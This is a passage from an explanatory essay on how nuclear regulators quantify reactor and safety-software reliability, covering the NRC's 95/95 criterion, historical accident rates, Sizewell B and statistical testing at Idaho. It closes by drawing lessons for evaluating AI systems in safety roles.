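A 5% chance of failure would be far too high for a reactor as a whole. The NRC accepts it here because it applies only after a large pipe has broken, and the analysis also assumes that one piece of safety equipment has failed at the same time. In its 2004 evaluation, the NRC adds that beyond 95%, uncertainty in the calculation is no longer a main factor in how reliable emergency cooling is; pumps that don't start matter more.

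Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 100,000 years of operation at one reactor. The chance per year that a pipe breaks and the cladding then exceeds the limit is at most

10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or one in two million. This assumes that the 5% bound is true. If an assessor has 5% doubt about that, and treats a false bound as certain failure, the x + y − xy formula raises the conditional probability to 9.75% and the total to about one in a million. The error chance δ therefore matters much less than it would if the 5% were the whole risk.

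Most of the safety in this calculation comes from how rarely the pipes break. If they broke a hundred times more often, the risk would be a hundred times higher, and cooling simulations would not show this, however many were run. The break frequency therefore needs its own evidence, from operating experience, expert judgement and models of how cracks grow. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2026) concerns new industry calculations with a crack-growth program. According to the industry, these give frequencies similar to earlier estimates. For the largest pipes, experts had estimated a frequency well below the 10⁻⁵ I used as an illustration.

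The 2,200°F limit is meant to keep the cladding from becoming brittle, and the metal melts only at about 3,300°F. If the cladding does break, the reactor vessel and the containment building still stand between the fuel and the public. These barriers are not fully independent, since an accident that damages the core also puts pressure on the containment, but several more things would have to go wrong after the limit was exceeded before there was a large release.

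The limits can be wrong, which in guaranteed-safe AI would be an error in the safety specification. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* proposes new limits because research found additional ways for hot cladding to become brittle. A plant could meet the 95/95 criterion for the old limits and still have cladding that shatters. The 2,200°F limit was still in force in July 2026.

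An AI developer could simulate 59 deployments without a disaster and correctly claim, with 95% confidence, that the probability of disaster is at most 5% per deployment. The arithmetic would be the same as for a reactor, but the developer's 5% would apply to every deployment, not only to those in which something unlikely had already happened. To use the nuclear precedent, the developer would need separate evidence that the dangerous situation is rare and that other safeguards would probably contain the harm. Rarity is hard to show if users can create the dangerous situation whenever they like.

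### Adding up the ways to damage a core

*Probabilistic risk assessment* applies this multiplication to a whole plant. Analysts list the events that could start an accident and trace what happens as each safety system works or fails. They use fault trees to estimate the failure probabilities, then add up the likelihoods of all the sequences that end with a damaged core.

For example, suppose a plant loses outside power once every 30 years, its emergency generators then all fail one time in 1,000, and in a tenth of those cases nobody restores power before the core overheats. The probability of core damage from this sequence is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year. A full assessment contains thousands of sequences.

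Under the NRC's safety goals, adopted in 1986, living near a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a person's risk of accidental death or to their risk of dying from cancer. Because that is hard to calculate, the NRC uses benchmarks of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for a large early release of radioactive material. These are targets for average estimates and have no fixed confidence level.

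The NRC also doesn't approve a plant on these numbers alone. It still applies *deterministic* rules, which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines as rules that assess safety without considering how likely an event is. One such rule requires safety systems to work despite any single failure. An operator who wants to change a plant has to show that the calculated risk stays low and that the plant keeps enough safety margin and several layers of protection.

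This caution stems partly from a dispute over the first full assessment, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. The study estimated that a reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years, and its executive summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites. Critics objected that the study understated its uncertainty and poorly handled failures that share a cause. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that the methods were valuable. It couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but it was sure the stated error ranges were too narrow. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figures reliable.

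Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on, so its list of dangers was more useful than its estimate of the total risk.

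### Comparing the calculations with history

Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with three severe core-damage accidents at large commercial plants: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. This is one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Fukushima damaged three cores, so counting damaged reactors instead of accidents gives five in 20,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Including partial melts at early and experimental reactors would raise the figure.

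Three accidents are too few to estimate the core-damage frequency precisely. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. This range includes the NRC's benchmark of 10⁻⁴, but many plants have lower calculated frequencies. If every reactor had had a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 0.8%.

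This is evidence that calculated figures of this size were too low for the world's reactors as a group. It doesn't refute any one plant's assessment, because the reactors differ greatly in design, Chernobyl's had dangerous features that Western plants lack, and operators made many changes after each accident.

Fukushima shows how such a calculation can be badly wrong. In the example with outside power and emergency generators, the generators all failed one time in a thousand. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off outside power, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded nearly all the generators and much of the electrical equipment. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of about 6 metres. A wave of that greater height made failure almost certain, so multiplying the small failure probabilities from ordinary generator tests would have been meaningless.

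### Testing software that shuts down a reactor

A reactor's protection system monitors measurements such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they become dangerous. Because it rarely has to act, regulators can express its reliability as a probability of failure per demand. This makes statistical testing far more practical than it is for flight-control software with a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. A system that is needed once a year and fails once in 10,000 demands fails on average once in 10,000 years. Butler and Finelli also allowed that testers of slow systems like this one can skip the wait between inputs.

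The safety principles of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation generally rule out operators' claims of fewer than one failure in 100,000 demands where a common cause could disable a whole system. For a single system that depends on software, several European regulators jointly advise extreme caution about any claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands. These limits are judgements about how much the available evidence can support. A developer can't justify a stronger claim by multiplying the failure probabilities of similar computers.

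Sizewell B, an English reactor that began operating in 1995, was the main test of this approach. Its primary protection system relies on software, and the original target was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. After long arguments over whether anyone could demonstrate this, the safety case turned out to need only one in 1,000. A second system without software can also shut the reactor down for faults expected more than about once in 1,000 years. Only rarer faults depend on the primary system alone, so if it fails once in 1,000 demands, an unprotected fault is expected less than once in a million years.

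Under the clean-sample rule, it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000 demands, and about 46,000 to show that it is at most one in 10,000. British regulators treat such tests as only part of the case. They also want evidence that the developer worked to high standards, and an independent examination of the finished software, which at Sizewell B included mathematical analysis of the code.

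In 1997, Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed that when a test of this kind finds a failure, fixing the fault and repeating the whole test, ignoring the earlier successes, isn't always as cautious as it looks. The failure is also evidence that the developer's methods leave faults behind, and the fix may not work. If the tester assumes the fix made no difference and keeps counting, one failure raises the number of tests needed to show a failure probability below one in 1,000 at 99% confidence from about 4,600 to about 6,600.

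### Ten thousand tests in Idaho

The most detailed US example is an NRC research project described by Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach* (2017). They tested a digital system that can shut down the Advanced Test Reactor at Idaho National Laboratory if something goes wrong in one of its experimental cooling loops.

To make the tests resemble real demands, they took the 200 most important combinations of failures that would require a shutdown from the reactor's risk assessment, and sampled them according to their estimated frequencies. They then chose details at random, such as how long a failing valve takes to close, and simulated the resulting temperatures, pressures and flows. A computer fed these readings to the real control hardware and recorded whether the hardware sent a shutdown signal in time.

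The target was one failure in 10,000 demands. Chu and colleagues chose 10,000 tests because, with a uniform prior, that many tests without a failure give a mean failure probability of almost exactly 10⁻⁴. The 95th percentile of the posterior is 3 × 10⁻⁴, so a regulator who wanted 95% confidence that the system meets the target would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

Deciding what counted as a failure was harder than the statistics. In the first set of 10,000 tests, 964 shutdown signals came early, 27 came late, and one apparently never came. Chu and colleagues repeated the test with the missing signal 100 times without reproducing the problem, and attributed it to the test equipment. They then improved the equipment and reran the 10,000 scenarios, and 16 signals came early and 45 late. They traced these errors to small inaccuracies in the hardware that converts signals, and counted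 no software failures.

Their explanation may well be right, but the result depends on it. Counting the one missing signal as a failure would double the average to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and raise the 95th percentile to about 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. The 100 successful repeats also can't rule out a rare timing fault, because the control system and the test computer ran on unsynchronised clocks, so the same scenario could play out slightly differently each time. A fault that appeared in 1% of repeats would have about a 37% chance of not appearing in any of the 100. If the 45 late signals counted as failures, the average would be 4.6 × 10⁻³, although Chu and colleagues note that those signals may still have met the design's time limits.

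The test conditions were also simplified. The simulator covered only part of the cooling equipment, many random details came from uniform distributions chosen for convenience, and most of the system's other inputs held fixed dummy values. Chu and colleagues write that the effect of such simplifications is hard to quantify. According to a separate result, however, even a much higher failure probability would barely change the reactor's estimated risk of core damage, because another protection system backs this one up.

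The project showed that such testing is feasible, but its result didn't become a basis for licensing. According to the foreword to the work by Chu and colleagues, the NRC was licensing digital systems by deterministic engineering criteria, and experts hadn't agreed on how to quantify the systems' reliability.

### AI in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have been even more cautious about AI. The NRC's strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 prepares its staff to review AI and classifies uses of AI by autonomy, from systems that only inform people to systems that operate without them. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators advise developers to consider how much autonomy an AI system has and what would happen if it failed, and to design the surrounding plant so that people or conventional equipment can contain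 the failure. They don't specify how many tests without a failure would qualify a neural network for a safety function.

Early uses of AI at nuclear plants have not involved controlling reactors. In 2024, for example, the Diablo Canyon plant in California began installing a generative AI system to help staff search technical documents.

A neural network that decided when to shut down a reactor could be tested in the same way as the system in Idaho, because the test uses only inputs and outputs. If the network were frozen, 46,000 demands without a failure would support, at 99% confidence, a failure probability of no more than one in 10,000 per demand. But British regulators would also ask for the other evidence they wanted at Sizewell B, including an independent analysis of how the software works, and nobody can yet supply a comparable analysis for a large neural network.
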